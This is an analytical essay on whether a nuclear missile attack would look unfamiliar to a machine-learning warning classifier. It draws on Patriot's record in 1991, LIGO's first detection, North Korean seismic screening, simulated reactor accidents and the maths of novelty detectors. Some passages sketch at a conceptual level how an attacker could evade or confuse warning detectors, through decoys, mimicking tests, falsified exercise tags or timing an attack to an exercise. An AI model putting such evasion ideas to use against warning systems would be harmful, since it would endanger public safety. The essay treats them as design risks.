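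Satellites built to detect intercontinental missiles also detected much smaller Scuds in the 1991 war, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the difference between a test and an attack with the same missile is minor. The satellites had already had years to record similar missiles, some of them in combat. Studies in 1974 and 1975 had shown that the satellites could detect tactical missiles, which somewhat surprised their operators, according to The Space Review. Iraq had also fired Scuds at Iran in the 1988 "war of the cities," at a higher rate than the 14.7 launches a week that PBS gives for 1991.

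It is harder to say how complete the detection was. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* reports that official accounts put the number of Scud strikes at 86, but the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* cautions that even official logs often disagreed on details. The evidence supports the claim that the satellites could detect Scuds in combat, but not that they detected every one.

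The satellites also produced false alarms. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* attributes most of the war's false Scud alerts to people misinterpreting the first infrared detections. A combat zone has many heat sources other than missiles. At least two more false alarms came from a radar Iraq used to track the weather balloons that Scud crews needed to measure the wind. The missiles may have looked the same as in a test, but their surroundings were different. A classifier that recognizes a missile against a peacetime background could still confuse a wartime fire or explosion with a launch.

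Patriot, the US Army's air-defense system, had a harder time. The Army had never used it against Scuds and learned more about how they flew with each launch. Iraq had lengthened the missiles' fuel sections, and the poorly designed missiles often broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere. A test against a target that stayed intact would not have prepared Patriot for this. *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, a 1992 report by the House Committee on Governmental Operations, found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired in the war went after debris or false targets.

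A Patriot crew that judged the system by its own reports would have wrongly thought it was working well against the new target. The system recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near where the computer had calculated the Scud should be, whether or not the warhead was there. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defense analyst, told the committee that Patriots missed some warheads by hundreds of meters while their crews reported hits.

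Official estimates of the share of Scuds that Patriot destroyed fell from 100 percent during the war to 96, 80 and then 70 percent as investigators looked more closely. By 1992 the Army believed that Patriot had destroyed as many as 52 percent of the Scuds, but it had high confidence in the kill for only 25 percent of the warheads targeted. The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the evidence for Congress. Its report *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill in about 9 percent of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. The evidence for another 16 percent was weaker, and included radar data showing only that a Patriot had come close. GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to settle the question, so the 9 percent measures how often strong evidence survived, and the true success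 rate could have been higher or lower.

Experts disagreed about the video evidence. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied videotapes of roughly 25 attempted interceptions and estimated that all but two to four had missed by hundreds of meters or more. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at CSIS, objected that a Scud at full speed travels 35 meters between video frames, so a hit can look like a late explosion behind the target. That effect seems too small to explain a miss of several hundred meters. But the GAO report *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) found that experts from universities, industry and government doubted that television footage could reliably show hits or misses.

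Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organization MITRE, argued that damage on the ground was better evidence than the videos. A Scud's 500 to 600 pounds of explosive would have wrecked most buildings it hit, and populated areas suffered much less destruction than expected from the number of missiles. But GAO pointed out that some units had not looked for damage, and the committee noted that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged turned out to be duds.

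The dispute matters less here than it did to the Army, because a system can recognize a missile and still fail to intercept it. Patriot's fuse performed badly at the speeds involved, and might have done so against a familiar target. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a battery failed to track and intercept a Scud because a software error made its calculations less accurate the longer it ran. It had been running for over 100 hours, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The interceptors that chased debris are better evidence of trouble with unfamiliar inputs, since the debris came from behavior that Patriot handled poorly.

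Satellites detected the missiles while their motors burned, when a missile's design largely determines what the sensor measures. Patriot's radar observed the same missiles minutes later, when it had to pick out a warhead after a badly made missile had broken up. The claim that a missile fired in war looks like one fired in a test is therefore strongest for infrared data from the first minutes of flight. It is weaker for later radar data, because debris or an attacker's decoys can change what the sensors measure.

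### The missile, the raid and the political context

Whether an attack is new depends on what one compares. A single missile may look familiar even if the raid it belongs to does not. A raid may also resemble one from an earlier war but occur in a political situation that has no precedent.

A detector that judges one missile at a time might use brightness, burn time and staging as inputs. If the satellites have recorded many tests of the same type of missile, each missile in an attack should look familiar. The detector could still raise a flag during a large attack, simply because it would judge so many missiles. Suppose that it flags 1 percent of familiar launches and that the attack consists of 300 missiles. It would flag about three of them, and if the errors were independent, the probability of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. These flags would be ordinary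 errors, distributed more or less at random, and the other 297 or so missiles would pass as familiar.

For the raid, the simplest useful input is the number of missiles that rise at about the same time. Suppose that past data average 2 simultaneous launches, with a standard deviation of 5. An attack of 300 missiles would then score:

(300 − 2) / 5 = 59.6

With a threshold of 3, the detector would flag anything over 17 launches. A score of about 60 is far above the threshold, even though each missile might have an ordinary burn time.

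Launch counts cannot follow a bell curve, because no count falls below zero and most would be small. If they did, a score of 60 would be all but impossible. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a curve of any shape, limits the share of values at least *k* standard deviations from the average to 1/*k*², or about 1 in 3,550 here. That is still rare, but much less so than a bell curve would imply.

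The result depends on which launches went into the average. Suppose that the past data consist of 1,000 short periods with the figures above, and that developers add 100 periods from a regional war, each with a wave of 30 missiles. The average rises to about 4.5 and the standard deviation to about 9.4:

| Missiles launched together | Score from the original data | Score after adding the wartime waves |
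|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | about 0 |
| 30 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 59.6 | about 32 |

With only the original data, the detector would flag a wave of 30 missiles, about the size of those Iran launched in June 2025. With the wartime waves included, the same wave would fall below the threshold. Crews would then not get a flag for every salvo in a regional war, but a detector that measured only the number of missiles would also miss a nuclear attack of 30. With either set of data, it would flag an attack of 300 but not the five missiles in Petrov's false alarm.

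The length of the counting period also matters. By Cicurel's count, Iran fired 428 missiles on the first day of the 2026 war, so a detector that counted launches per day could have a number above 300 in its training data, but one that counted over ten minutes probably would not, because Iran spread its missiles over many salvos.

Designers can make a raid of intercontinental missiles stand out more by combining measurements. A wave of 30 missiles might be familiar from Iran's wars, and each plume from a Russian test. A detector that checks the number and the plumes separately could find both familiar, but one that checks them together could flag the attack, because it would have no example of 30 such plumes rising at once. Including the launch locations and direction of flight could help in the same way.

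The political context is even further from what a satellite measures. Long War Journal lists a purported reason for each Iranian operation. In April 2024 it was retaliation for an attack on a diplomatic building in Damascus, and in June 2026 it was an attempt to make Israel stop attacking Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. An infrared sensor would have recorded hot motors both times. It would also have done so if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, although a nuclear attack would have been unlike any previous missile attack.

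Designers could add political inputs, such as reports of troop movements or the state of relations between two governments. The detector might then flag an attack as highly unusual even if the missiles and the size of the raid looked ordinary. But it might also flag an unprecedented crisis even if nobody had fired anything. Political inputs could raise both the hit rate and the false-flag rate, and the false flags would tend to come when leaders were already worried about an attack.

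Even if every missile in an attack looks like one fired in a test, the attack as a whole can still be out-of-distribution. Whether it is depends on which inputs the designers choose for the classifier, so the claim that "a nuclear attack is out-of-distribution" is incomplete until someone specifies them.

### What an attacker could change

The comparison with tests also assumes that an attacker would fire familiar missiles in familiar ways, which some attackers would have reasons to avoid. A government might keep a new missile in reserve and not test it where foreign sensors could record it, though it would then know less about whether the missile worked. It could also fire a known missile on an unusual path, such as a flatter one that gives radars less time to detect it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union deployed a weapon that could enter orbit and approach the United States from the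 south, avoiding the radars that faced north.

Iran changed several things at once in June 2025, according to Cicurel. After the first three nights, it moved from large waves to small ones of one to three missiles, followed by larger ones of 15 to 25, and spread them over more of the day. Israeli strikes had damaged its launch sites in the west, so it fired from further east. It also appears to have turned to more advanced weapons. Iran claimed to have launched a Sejjil, a longer-range missile, on June 19. Three days later, its state television claimed it had launched a Khorramshahr-4, which carries at least twice the payload of the missiles used earlier. After the change in tactics, Israel intercepted 83 percent of the missiles threatening populated areas, compared with 90 to 93 percent over the whole war.

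A classifier trained on the first three nights would have faced different wave sizes, launch areas and possibly plumes within two weeks. Iran probably made these changes to protect its launchers and get past Israel's defenses, but they would also have changed the classifier's data. Developers could retrain the classifier during a regional war, but a nuclear attack might be over before they could do so.

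An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to avoid being flagged. A few missiles of a familiar type might look like a test at first, especially if the attacker had announced one for that day. The disguise would be harder to maintain as the number of missiles grew or their course toward a target became clear. Another attacker might trigger flags deliberately, for example with unusual decoys, hoping to make the crew distrust a correct warning.

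Strikes on the sensors would change the data in a different way. Iran hit radar systems and satellite communications at US bases in five Gulf states during the 2026 war, according to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026). General Whiting, a senior US commander, also said that key radars had been hit (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve,’*). An attack on North America might begin with similar strikes, or with interference with satellites.

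Strategic Command's instruction shows how much can depend on a single sensor. Hayes explains that the theater warning system has full coverage of an area only if two infrared satellites can view the same missile from different angles. The two views help crews locate the missile in three dimensions and identify it. If one satellite stopped working, the other could still measure the plume, but the missile's position and course would be less certain. A detector trained on data from both satellites might then flag every launch in the area, including a routine space launch, because one of its usual measurements was missing.

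## The reply that simulation can supply the missing examples

No sensor has recorded a large raid by intercontinental missiles, but engineers can calculate what one would look like. They understand how rocket motors burn and missiles fly, and can check their calculations against recorded tests. Developers could add simulated attacks to the classifier's training data until a real attack would no longer be out-of-distribution. A novelty detector trained on the same data should then not flag a real attack as novel.

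### How engineers simulate an attack

Engineers can build a simulated attack in stages. A plume model uses the missile's fuel, thrust and altitude to calculate how much infrared light its exhaust gives off. A trajectory model applies thrust, gravity and air resistance to find where the missile is at each moment. A sensor model then calculates what a satellite or radar would record, including blur, electronic noise and sunlight reflected off clouds. Finally, someone has to design the raid by choosing how many missiles launch, when and where they launch, and where they are heading.

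Let *s* stand for all these settings, *g* for the calculation and *n* for the noise. The simulated sensor data are then:

*x* = *g*(*s*) + *n*

Developers can train a classifier on simulated attacks whose settings are drawn at random from wide ranges, such as burn times up to 20 percent shorter or longer than in known tests, and raids of 1 to 2,000 missiles. Machine-learning researchers call this domain randomization. Developers don't have to guess the exact settings of an unknown attack, but they hope it will fall somewhere among the simulated ones.

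For that to happen, the real attack's settings must lie within the chosen ranges, and *g* and *n* must be close to reality. Developers have to guess what an enemy will do when they choose the ranges, whereas *g* and *n* depend on physics and engineering. Wide ranges are also hard to cover. Six settings with ten values each give a million combinations, and twelve settings give a trillion. A model can often handle cases between its examples, so developers needn't run every combination, but they would have to leave large parts of the space thinly covered.

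Adding simulated attacks also changes how often each kind of event occurs in the training data. A developer could easily simulate as many attacks as there are recorded space launches. Unless the developer corrects for this, the classifier would treat attacks as no rarer than space launches.

### The first gravitational wave

The best evidence for this reply comes from physics. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that Albert Einstein predicted in 1916. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for them with detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, each of which compares the lengths of its two 4-kilometer arms. Before September 2015, nobody had directly detected a gravitational wave or observed two black holes merging. But physicists had already computed a large library of the waveforms that such mergers would produce.

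On September 14, 2015, both detectors recorded a signal that rose in frequency from 35 to 250 hertz in a fraction of a second. The discovery paper, *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016), describes a search that compared the data with about 250,000 computed waveforms for pairs of objects with masses from 1 to 99 times that of the sun. The signal matched the waveform for two merging black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses.

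The team also had to find out how often noise alone would produce such a match. A real wave reaches both sites within 10 milliseconds, so the team shifted one detector's data by much more than that and counted the matches that remained, nearly all of which had to be coincidences. About ten million shifts gave the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise, and none of it matched as well as the signal. After a correction for having searched three classes of event, the team put the false-alarm rate at less than one in 203,000 years. For the 16 days of data in the analysis, the probability of a false alarm was therefore at most about:

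16 days / 203,000 years ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

The detection had a significance of more than 5.1 standard deviations. It clearly shows that a search built on computed examples can recognize the first real one.

But a search that used no computed waveforms found the signal first. *Localization and broadband follow-up of the gravitational-wave transient GW150914* (2016) reports that four searches were running live that day. Two of them looked for bursts of energy that appeared in both detectors, without using computed waveforms. One reported the signal within three minutes, and the other confirmed it within a few hours. The other two used computed waveforms, but LIGO had set them up only for mergers involving neutron stars, which are lighter than these black holes, and they reported nothing. The search that included black holes was run later, on stored data.

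| Search | Live result | False-alarm rate after full analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of any shape | Reported within three minutes | Less than 1 in 22,500 years |
| Computed waveforms, neutron-star mergers only | Nothing | None, since it found no signal |
| Computed waveforms, black holes included | Not running live | Less than 1 in 203,000 years |

*Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026), a later review, gives a different reason why the live waveform searches reported nothing: the detectors had been switched on only two days before. The 2016 account is more convincing because it comes from the people who ran the searches and identifies a specific setting.

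If that account is right, the live waveform searches failed because of what their designers had chosen to look for. The physics was sound, and the right waveforms could have been included in the live library. A warning classifier could fail in the same way if its developers simulated the missiles well but chose the wrong kinds of raid to simulate.

The search that succeeded was closer to a novelty detector, since it did not require the signal's shape in advance. It was stricter than most novelty detectors because a burst had to look the same in two detectors 3,000 kilometers apart, a requirement similar to the US practice of checking satellites against radars. It still relied on some assumptions, since the quoted rate of 1 in 22,500 years applies to signals that rise in frequency, as mergers do. Without that restriction, the rate was 1 in 8,400 years.

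LIGO also had time that a warning crew would not have. The live search had limited data on the first day and could only put the false-alarm rate below 0.371 a year, or about one every 2.7 years. The team took almost two days to alert astronomers, who did not learn until October 3 that the source was a pair of black holes. Before then, some had pointed their telescopes at nearby galaxies to look for a collision of neutron stars or an exploding star. Officers at a warning center would have to act on something like the first day's figure.

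The time-shifting method measured how often noise would cause a false alarm, but the physicists still needed simulations to find out how many real mergers they would detect. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions*, used simulated mergers to estimate that the burst searches could detect events like GW150914 out to an average of about 2 billion light-years. They could rely on this estimate because general relativity had passed earlier tests and because the masses and spins of two black holes largely determine the wave's shape. No comparable theory predicts how a government would arrange a nuclear attack.

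### How LIGO ruled out a planted signal

The 2015 signal matched the calculations so well that some people suspected a test. LIGO regularly tests itself with simulated signals. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes "software injections," which analysts add to the recorded data, and "hardware injections," in which a device pushes a detector's mirrors as a passing wave would. In earlier observing runs, a small team also planted "blind injections" without telling their colleagues.

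One of these came in September 2010. The scientists on duty recognized the pattern of a merger. According to LIGO, they knew that it might be a test but that they should act as if it were real. The analysis took six months. Scientific American reports that by the time the team learned the signal had been planted, it had written a paper and voted on whether to announce a discovery.

The 2015 signal arrived during an engineering run, four days before observations were due to begin, while the team was still testing software. In the slides *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection* (Evans, 2015), LIGO physicist Matthew Evans asked, "Is GW150914 too perfect to be real?" He reported that nobody had made an injection, and that nobody could have made one in the normal way because the team had not yet calculated the filters that would turn a desired wave into the right push on the Louisiana detector's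 mirrors.

The engineers then looked for signs of an accident or a hoax. An internal report on the instruments (LIGO, 2015) describes how they checked every digital channel that could have moved the mirrors, from 10 seconds before the event to 10 seconds after, and found only the expected steady signals. They also traced the event through the control system. A gravitational wave first shows up in the light reaching the output sensors, and engineers can calculate how it should look at each later point. The event matched those calculations at every point, which a signal added further along would not have done.

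They found one gap, in a device that pushes on the mirrors. Its monitors were not sensitive enough to catch a fake signal entering through its test inputs. Staff inspected the equipment in Louisiana 8 days after the event and in Washington 15 days after, and found nothing plugged in. Evans concluded that a fake was not strictly impossible but would have required a conspiracy among LIGO's most knowledgeable people.

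A good simulation has the same shape as a real wave, so none of these checks depended on the signal's shape. The team had to find out how the signal had entered the system.

### North Korea's tests and an older rule

Seismologists had hundreds of real nuclear explosions to learn from, but they still had trouble applying one of their standard rules to North Korea's first tests. The rule separates underground explosions from earthquakes by comparing two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude measures short waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and surface-wave magnitude measures longer waves that travel along its surface. An explosion pushes outward from a small space almost instantly, while in an earthquake rock slips along a fault, so an explosion tends to produce weaker surface waves than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude.

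Seismologists plotted past events by their two magnitudes and drew a line between earthquakes and explosions. The international organization that monitors nuclear testing uses such a line to screen out events that look like earthquakes, so experts can concentrate on the rest. The explosions used to draw the line came from the older nuclear powers' test sites, and many were far larger than North Korea's first tests.

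The tests of October 2006 and May 2009 produced stronger surface waves than seismologists expected from explosions of their size. This put them close to the line dividing explosions from earthquakes instead of clearly on the explosion side. Seismologists still recognized them as explosions from other evidence, such as the relative strength of different high-frequency waves, and North Korea had announced both tests. But an automatic screen using that line might dismiss a nuclear test as an earthquake, so seismologists redrew the line to screen out fewer small events.

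The physical idea behind the rule still held, since the surface waves were weaker than those of a typical earthquake. The problem was that the older examples had not settled where to draw the line for small explosions. A warning classifier could have the same problem if its developers extended a pattern from single test launches to a raid of hundreds. Seismologists could use the new tests to correct their rule, but the classifier's developers might get their first real example only when the classifier had to detect an attack.

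### Unseen accidents in a simulated reactor

Serious reactor accidents are also too rare to supply many real examples. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) describes a classifier and novelty detector for diagnosing them. All the data come from a public collection of simulated accident runs. The classifier learned four families of accident: loss of coolant, ruptured steam-generator tubes, main steam line breaks, and feedwater line breaks. The detector scored each new run by its distance from the nearest training examples.

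The test then included kinds of event that were absent from the model's training data, and five of these had enough runs to give meaningful results. With the false-alarm target at 5 percent, the detector wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the familiar accidents. It flagged nearly all runs of four of the new kinds, including the sudden withdrawal of control rods and a break in the letdown line, which carries coolant out of the reactor for treatment. But it flagged only 8.8 percent of moderator dilution runs, in which the coolant's chemistry changes slowly and the sensor readings drift with it.

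The same thing happened when the test withheld each familiar family in turn. The detector caught nearly all the accidents in three of the families, but only 36 percent of the main steam line breaks, which resemble some of the accidents it had learned. The hit rate ranged from about 9 to 100 percent with the same kind of detector, so an average across accidents would be a poor guide to any particular one.

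The scoring method mattered too. An earlier version caught only 13 percent of the letdown line breaks, and a change in how it measured distance raised this to nearly 100 percent. (The paper's conclusion still lists these breaks among the hard cases, contrary to its own results.)

With a very strict false-alarm target of 1 percent and an added safety margin, 142 familiar runs were too few to set a threshold, so the detector flagged nothing. By the paper's formula, a detector that may flag only a fraction *q* of familiar events needs at least 1/*q* − 1 of them to set its threshold. For one in 100,000, that is 99,999 events. At the rough rates that Hayes's figures imply for Buckley, the sensors would need about 7 to 23 years to record that many missiles. Developers could add simulated launches to reach that number, but the false-flag rate would then also depend on the simulator.

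Both the familiar and the unseen accidents were simulated, so the study did not test how the detector would perform in a real plant. The paper acknowledges that its safety margin does not protect against arbitrary differences between the simulator and the plant. In a real plant, the detector might flag even a familiar accident as unfamiliar because the sensors had aged in a way the simulator left out. A detector trained on simulated attacks could likewise flag a real attack as unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to the enemy.

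### Models that learn the simulator

Feldman (2020), in *Training robust anomaly detection using ML-Enhanced simulations*, addressed the same shortage of examples for satellites. Most satellites work normally for most of their lives, so engineers have few recordings of failures and turn to simulation. Feldman warned that simulated data are often "too clean." A detector trained on them may be unable to tell ordinary noise from a real fault.

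Feldman's remedy uses learned models to make a simple simulator more realistic. One neural network learns to turn the simulator's crude output into the smooth signal of a real satellite. Feldman isolates the noise in real recordings by subtracting a moving average. A second network learns to imitate this noise while a third learns to distinguish the imitation from the original, and each improves by training against the other. Adding the imitation noise to the smooth signal gives the finished training example.

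Clean data could do more harm in missile warning. All the attacks in the training set would be simulated, while most of the harmless launches would be recordings. A classifier might find it easiest to separate the two groups by some mark of the simulator, such as noise that is slightly too regular. It would then do very well in development, because every attack in the test set would carry the same mark. A real attack would lack that mark, so the classifier might label it harmless.

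Developers can reduce this risk by simulating harmless launches as well, so that the simulator's mark no longer identifies an attack. They can also add simulated missiles to real recordings of the background, much as LIGO's analysts do with software injections. As a check, they can train a separate model to distinguish simulated test launches from recordings of the same tests. If the model does no better than chance, the simulator has probably left no obvious mark.

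These remedies work well for the plume, the trajectory and the sensor noise, which developers can compare with recordings, but they don't help with the raid as a whole, because no recording of one exists. Feldman similarly left open whether the enhanced data would be valid for unusual cases that neither real satellites nor the best simulators had covered. The demonstration used only two artificial sine waves, because the pandemic kept Feldman from the high-quality satellite simulators.

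### An enemy who does not follow the script

Even with a perfect model of missiles and sensors, someone must decide what the simulated enemy does. A scripted raid reflects its planners' beliefs about how many missiles a government would fire, at which targets and in what order. A real enemy may attack differently, sometimes because it has guessed what the planners expect.

McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a report by the research organization CNA for the State Department, that crises and wars are rare and usually unlike one another, so most of the available data come from peacetime competition. Their example is an AI that guides a missile around enemy defenses. Its developers might try to supply the missing wartime data by training it on the defenses they anticipate in wartime, as well as on the enemy's peacetime defenses.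 If the enemy does something else, the AI may neither recognize the difference nor adapt to it.

A defender of simulation can answer that an enemy's choices are limited. A government can only fire the missiles it has, from places where it can put them, along paths that physics allows. Within those limits, developers can simulate attacks that planners consider foolish, such as the five-missile attack that Petrov's warning system reported, along with the large ones that planners expect. This gives simulation an advantage over human expectations, because adding an implausible attack to a training set takes almost no extra work.

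It only works for features that someone has thought to vary, however. Suppose that eight features of a raid matter to the classifier, and that the developers' range for each has a 90 percent chance of including what the enemy does. If the eight are independent, the chance that all of them fall within range is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

The features would probably not be independent, since a government that breaks with expectations in one way may do so in several. That would make the chance of an attack falling inside the range higher than 43 percent, but the attacks outside it would be stranger. The calculation also leaves out any feature missing from the list. For example, a simulator built before 1991 could have varied a Scud's speed and angle without making it break apart in flight, as the missiles that Patriot faced did.

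Exercises are another source of artificial attacks, and they tend to be more predictable than a randomized simulator. Frank Nuño, a naval officer with experience in nuclear command and control, and Vaughn Standley, a specialist in detecting nuclear explosions, reported in War on the Rocks that planners write nuclear war scenarios months in advance so that participants can adjust their schedules. The crews don't know the exact scenario, but it usually follows a pattern. Political friction leads to a higher alert, extra staff arrive, the crisis gets worse, command aircraft take off and the nuclear exchange begins.

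A classifier trained on such exercises with political inputs could learn to treat the buildup as part of an attack. It would then be poorly prepared for an attack without one. Sensor data alone would carry less of this bias, but planners would still have chosen the exercise's raid.

Nuño and Standley want commanders to depart from the script. They propose a "red team," a group that plays the enemy and could combine a surprise nuclear strike with cyberattacks and false information. They concede that the size of the command system makes this hard to do. It would be much easier for a classifier, because a simulator can produce thousands of raids without disrupting anyone's schedule. The objection that exercises are planned months ahead therefore applies strongly to training on exercise data but only weakly to simulation in general.

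### When a test looks like an attack

More realistic simulated attacks can do more harm if they appear on live warning displays. On November 9, 1979, a test scenario on a training tape caused a false alarm by showing a large Soviet missile attack on displays at NORAD and other US command posts. Duty officers called a threat assessment conference, and fighter aircraft took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without him aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and the alarm ended within minutes. NORAD later moved this kind of testing to a separate facility.

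The check worked for much the same reason as LIGO's. The test data had entered the system after the sensors, so the sensors' records did not contain the attack. Nobody had to rely on whether the raid on the screen looked realistic, which it was designed to do.

Better simulation would have made the training examples for both a classifier and a novelty detector more like the test data. The classifier, if it had only these data to go on, would have been more confident that they showed an attack, and the novelty detector would have been less likely to flag them.

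The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real attack as a test. Every large nuclear raid shown on a warning screen has been an exercise or an error, so an exercise is the closest thing to a real attack that a crew has seen. Nuño and Standley observed that strict training rules and daily schedules can blur the line between training and reality. They thought that crews might consider their required rest first even in a real nuclear emergency, and that an operator told to respond without hesitation would still ask, "is this for real?" The LIGO team took weeks to answer much the same question about a real signal that looked too good.

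Developers would have trouble labeling exercise data. If they label a simulated raid "attack," the classifier will give the same label to a test scenario that reaches the live system by mistake. If they create a separate "exercise" label, the classifier may apply it to a real attack, which would resemble the exercises more than anything else in the training data. More examples would not help, because a perfect exercise and a real attack would produce identical inputs.

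The solution is to record where data come from. LIGO's hardware injections leave traces in many monitoring channels, so the team can identify a test without looking at the signal's shape. A warning system could similarly tag every artificial event, and the classifier could rely on the tag to tell whether an event is artificial. Such a tag would probably have been enough to identify the test data that caused the 1979 NORAD false alarm.

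Tags can fail, though, and someone who could attach an exercise tag to real sensor data might hide an attack, at least for a while. An attacker might also exploit an exercise without breaking into the system. Planners schedule large exercises months ahead and brief many people on them, so a government that learned the date could fire its missiles while crews were expecting simulated ones. The crews could still call the sensor sites, as they did in 1979, but that check took minutes, which could be much of the warning time for a missile fired from a submarine near the coast.

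## What novelty detectors respond to, and whether an attack would trigger one

Whether a novelty detector should flag a real attack depends on what its designers built it to find. A rarity detector flags inputs that are rare in the training data. A new-class detector flags inputs from a class the classifier has no label for. An error detector flags inputs the classifier will probably get wrong. Researchers have called all three tasks "out-of-distribution detection," so a claim that a detector "works" can refer to any of them.

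### Three meanings of "working"

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give formal definitions of these goals. Let Ω(*x*) be the true label of an input *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's label. The classifier's scope is the set of inputs it labels correctly:

*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

A perfect error detector flags every input the classifier mislabels and no others. A perfect rarity detector flags inputs that don't resemble the training data, regardless of the classifier's answer. Detecting new classes overlaps with detecting errors, because a classifier with no label for an event must mislabel it.

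A rarity detector would probably flag an attack only if the attack's measurements are rare, so it would probably not flag a single missile of a well-tested type or a raid that resembles many simulated ones.

Whether a new-class detector should flag an attack depends on the classifier's labels. If the labels are only background, space launch and missile test, an attack belongs to none of them and the detector should flag it. If the developers simulated attacks and labeled them "attack," a real one belongs to a known class, and the detector should let it pass even if it looks somewhat different from the simulations. *COOkeD* (2025) states this rule for images, counting pictures of known classes as familiar despite changes in lighting, style or quality, because the classifier ought to handle them. A classifier that used Strategic Command's "missile threat" category as a label would also have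 a class that covers a nuclear attack, even if nobody had simulated one.

An error detector should flag attacks that the classifier mislabels, for example as space launches, and pass attacks that the classifier labels correctly, regardless of how unusual the data look.

| Detector | Attack it should flag | Attack it should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | One with rare measurements | One that resembles recorded or simulated events |
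| New-class | Any, if no label covers attacks | Any, if a label covers attacks |
| Error | One that the classifier mislabels | One that the classifier labels correctly |

This considerably weakens the four-step argument, which is motivated by the worry that a working detector would make a crew distrust a correct warning. A perfect error detector would never flag a correct warning. Neither would a perfect new-class detector, because a classifier that correctly warns of an attack must already have a label for attacks. Only a rarity detector can work perfectly and still flag a correct warning. The argument therefore holds only if the designers chose to detect rarity and the attack's measurements are rare.

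Rarity is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and then 38 percent. They found no obvious step at which the images stopped belonging to the training distribution. There is likewise no obvious point at which a raid would leave the distribution as it grows from 5 missiles to 300.

They then asked how much safety a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would provide. They simulated one by giving it the right answers, and tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two neural networks for each. In most of the tests with new classes, it still missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors, because the classifier had made those errors on familiar images. In tests with blurred or brightened images, it also rejected many that the classifier had labeled correctly. *Can we Defend Against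 the Unknown?* (2024) also adopts the goal of detecting the classifier's errors, because even the training data usually contain images that the classifier gets wrong.

A related kind of monitor checks whether a system is operating under the conditions its designers specified. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It uses separate instruments to check, for example, that the aircraft is within 3 nautical miles of the runway and not banking by more than 10 degrees. Such a monitor should never flag a nuclear attack itself, because warning systems are designed with an attack in mind. It could still flag something that came with the attack, such as the loss of a satellite.

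Dario and colleagues also found that most methods presented as detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the classifier's internal features or its output. A flag from such a method could mean that the input is unusual or that the classifier has made an error on an ordinary one, and the score doesn't show which. The researchers would call these methods error detectors and judge them by how many errors they catch.

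### How detectors compute their scores

The simplest common method uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier gives each label *k* a raw score *z*ₖ, then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*_K))

This formula is called softmax. The detector's score is the largest of the *p*ₖ, known as the maximum softmax probability, and the detector flags the input if this score is too low. Suppose the raw scores are 1 for background, 2 for a space launch, 3 for a test and 6 for an attack. The probability for "attack" is then about 93 percent. If the raw score for an attack were only 3.2, its probability would be about 45 percent, and the probability for "test" would be about 37 percent. A detector with a threshold of 80 percent would flag the second event but not the first.

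The score measures doubt about which label to choose, not how unfamiliar the input is. A real attack could be unlike anything in the training data and still push the raw score for "attack" far above the others, so the crew would see a high-confidence "attack" label and no flag. A routine launch from a site used for both satellites and missile tests might raise a flag because two labels fit it about equally well.

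Another family of methods measures distance, using the numbers by which a neural network represents an input internally, called features. Write *e*(*x*) for the list of features, μ_c for the average list of class *c*, and Σ for a table of how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class is:

*d*² = the minimum, over all classes *c*, of (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)

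With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average, as in the earlier burn-time example. With several features, the method can also detect odd combinations. Suppose burn time and brightness have a correlation of 0.9, so that long burns nearly always come with bright plumes. A launch that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a *d* of about 1.5. A launch that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in burn time and 1.5 below in brightness has a *d* of about 6.7, though neither measurement is unusual by itself.

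The nearest-neighbor detector that Rainey and colleagues tested rescales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances, so only the proportions between features affect the distances. If a larger raid strengthened every feature in the same proportion, the rescaling would erase the difference.

All of these distances depend on which features the network has learned, and it learns features that help separate the labels it was trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one. The Mahalanobis distance achieved 0.537, while guessing gives 0.5. Training had not required the network to distinguish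 cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. Similarly, a classifier that learned to recognize individual missiles from their plumes might have no feature that records how many are rising.

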